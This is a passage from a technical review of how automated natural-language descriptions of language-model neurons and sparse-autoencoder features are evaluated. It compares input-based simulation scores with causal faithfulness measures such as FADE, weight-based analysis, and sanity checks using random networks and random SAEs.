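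Their results for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come close to showing what happens when researchers pick a wording by its simulation score. Transluce, a research lab, had generated several descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. These descriptions passed the input test for 90 per cent of neurons, compared with 86 per cent for ordinary descriptions and 71 to 74 per cent for output-based ones. On the output test, the output-based descriptions still did better than Transluce's, so selecting by simulation score did not remove the need to look at the neuron's effects. It's less clear what the selection added, because Transluce's procedure was also more complex in other ways.

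A feature's inputs and effects often have something in common. The team read both descriptions for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They say much the same | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output-based one is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

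For about 40% of the features in this sample, a good description of the inputs also roughly matches what the feature promotes. The share is probably lower among all features, since the sample excluded features whose descriptions failed either test.

Features whose descriptions score higher on inputs may even score lower on effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and *intervention scoring*, which measures how much easier it is to predict a description after reading text the model wrote while the feature's activation was altered. Because this correlation is across different features, it doesn't show that rewording one feature's description to fit its inputs better makes it a worse account of that feature's effects.

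### A separate score for faithfulness

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores inputs and effects separately, so we can see whether the two scores improve together. Three of its four measures concern inputs. *Clarity* is high if texts that a model writes from the description activate the feature. *Responsiveness* is high if natural texts that express the concept activate it more than other texts do. The third is purity, which van der Ben and colleagues borrowed for their paraphrase experiment.

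The fourth measure, *faithfulness*, concerns effects. The researchers have the subject model continue random texts while they set the feature to several different strengths, and a second model judges how many continuations express the described concept. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max\big(\max(R)-R_0,\,0\big)}{1-R_0},$$

where $R$ lists the share of continuations that express the concept at each strength, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off. If 2 per cent of continuations express the concept with the feature off and 30 per cent do at the most effective strength, the score is 0.28/0.98, or 0.29.

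Puri and colleagues compared four kinds of description for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| The team's own explainer, using the strongest texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Words that stand out statistically | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

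The team's descriptions scored higher than Neuronpedia's on all three input measures but the same on faithfulness. Descriptions that used the promoted tokens scored lowest on clarity and responsiveness and highest on faithfulness.

Other changes also raised clarity without raising faithfulness. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 and purity from 0.66 to 0.73, but left faithfulness at 0.17. Only very poor descriptions did clearly worse. Those by the small Llama 3.2 1B, which often failed to give a usable answer, had a purity of 0.35 and a faithfulness of 0.10.

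One possible reason is that a description can do well on this causal test by naming only the right general subject. Adding the exact condition under which the feature fires improves the match with inputs but doesn't help a judge recognize the subject in the model's continuations.

Puri and colleagues also examined simulation scores, using Transluce's descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. High simulation scores were thus a poor guide even to other measures of how well a description fits a feature's inputs.

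A low faithfulness score doesn't prove that a description is false. "Full stops" could perfectly describe when a neuron fires and still score zero if the neuron's effect is to produce capital letters and not more full stops. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept, and the researchers don't check whether the altered continuations still make sense. Neurons in Gemma 2 2B scored only about 0.01, but the intervention on them may have been weaker than the one on SAE features. The researchers multiplied each neuron's current activation, which does little when that activation is near zero, whereas they set SAE features to multiples of the highest activation observed.

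### The missing comparison of wordings

FADE's tables come closest to testing whether a higher-scoring description is truer of the mechanism, because they compare several descriptions of features from the same SAE. But the descriptions differ in content as well as wording, and the tables don't include simulation scores. The tables also report only averages, so they don't show whether individual features gained or lost faithfulness as their descriptions changed.

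Researchers could test this directly by taking a few hundred features, writing several paraphrases of each description plus a broader and a narrower version, and measuring both the simulation score and a causal score for every version. If the two scores rose and fell together within each feature, choosing the higher-scoring wording would make sense for causal work too. The tools already exist, since *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes descriptions in a structured language instead of ordinary prose, applies FADE's four measures, including faithfulness.

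Such a test would need to allow for the causal score's own bias towards broad wordings. Suppose amplifying a feature makes the model write about leftovers in 30 per cent of its continuations but doesn't make it write about other food more often. "Leftovers" would score about 0.3, and so would "food", since every text about leftovers is also about food. Faithfulness doesn't measure how much else a description covers, so it can't show that "food" is too broad.

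### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Amplifying a feature shows its effect on the model's words but not how it produces that effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer a feature's role from the model's weights, without using any texts or descriptions. They ask which input tokens would switch the feature on, which output tokens it promotes, and how it changes the next layer's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.

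Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the ten tokens it most favours are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A typical example promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". By this definition, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 SAEs are semantic on the output side. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers are semantic, but more than half in the last layer are. Many early features instead align with particular input tokens. These shares depend on the cut-offs they chose, and the definition excludes features whose abstract effect is spread over many different words.

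To check the results, Liu and Deng switched features off on texts where they fire strongly. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that fired at the same position and wrote into the network with similar strength. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its favoured token more than removing the other feature did, so the weights predicted a real effect.

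Other features mainly affect attention. Some make a token attend to a few particular kinds of earlier token. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature (the median for each group of tests). Some of these features don't favour any recognizable set of tokens.

A description that says only when such a feature fires could score 1 and still leave out its main function. Rewording the description within the usual format wouldn't fix this, because the explainer is given only the texts and activations. Liu and Deng see the two approaches as complementary, because activations show when a feature is present and weights show what it could do.

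### Random networks and random directions

If high scores were evidence of a learned mechanism, they should fall when there is none. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activity, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

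In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for random and trained networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector, so the network could no longer recognize the word. In the smallest models, however, trained networks scored higher than random ones.

In a network with random weights, "stop" and "bus" still produce different patterns of activity, and an SAE can find a feature that fires on "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" would then correctly describe when the feature fires, and its high score would be justified, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned.

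The study also found a difference between random and trained networks that the scores didn't reflect. Features in random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, while those in trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. High scores therefore don't show that a network has learned any mechanisms.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the directions $d_i$ at random values. In another, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. The rest of the SAE trained as usual.

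The paper's headline comparison shows how small the differences were:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An interpretability score of 0.87 therefore doesn't show that training has found the model's own directions. Success at targeted edits doesn't show this either, since the partly random SAE did just as well at them (last row). A successful edit shows that changing some features can change the model's behaviour as intended, but other sets of features may work equally well.

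Still, these SAEs learned a good deal. Even with fixed directions, training could find useful patterns of inputs. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to point somewhere new. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real concept, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, where each direction has 2,304 components. The experiment shows that the tests are too easy to pass, but not that trained SAEs are no better than random.

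A test on artificial data avoids this ambiguity because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activity from 3,200 directions, some of which were active far more often than others. All four kinds of SAE reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in this activity. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly those active most often, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. So a description could be true of an SAE feature that doesn't match anything the model uses.

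None of these experiments reworded a description, but they change how a high score should be interpreted. Whatever the wording, a high score is evidence that the description fits the feature's inputs, not that the feature is part of the model's mechanism.

### When a description of inputs is enough

Much of this criticism would not apply to a description meant only to state when a feature fires. Bills and colleagues stated that their method explains a neuron's behaviour only in terms of the input text. Zhang and Wang defend automated scores on similar grounds, treating a description's success on new texts as checkable evidence about the feature's behaviour, as long as it beats an uninformative baseline. For a researcher who wants to use a feature to flag texts about legal threats, for example, it matters when the feature fires, and its effect on the model's next word matters little.

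Bills and colleagues warned that high-scoring descriptions could fail badly on texts unlike those in the test, because they describe only a correlation. For example, a wording that scores well on web text may not predict when the feature fires in computer code. A high score also doesn't help someone who wants to edit or steer the model, because editing and steering depend on the feature's effects.

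The other defence is the saving in money and work. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their method could describe a million features for about 200 dollars, whereas Huang and colleagues had to design tasks for each concept and check that the model performed them perfectly. Paulo and Belrose needed about 327 million predictions to rebuild a single set of features from descriptions.

Compute requirements are a weaker argument against the newer methods. Vocabulary projection needs only one matrix multiplication to find the tokens a feature promotes. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues uses 36 short continuations per feature, or at most about 900 generated tokens, far fewer than a simulation test on 100 texts reads, although the researchers must first find suitable strengths for the intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy and compensate by averaging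 over thousands of features, so in its present form it is better suited to comparing methods than to choosing between two wordings for one feature.
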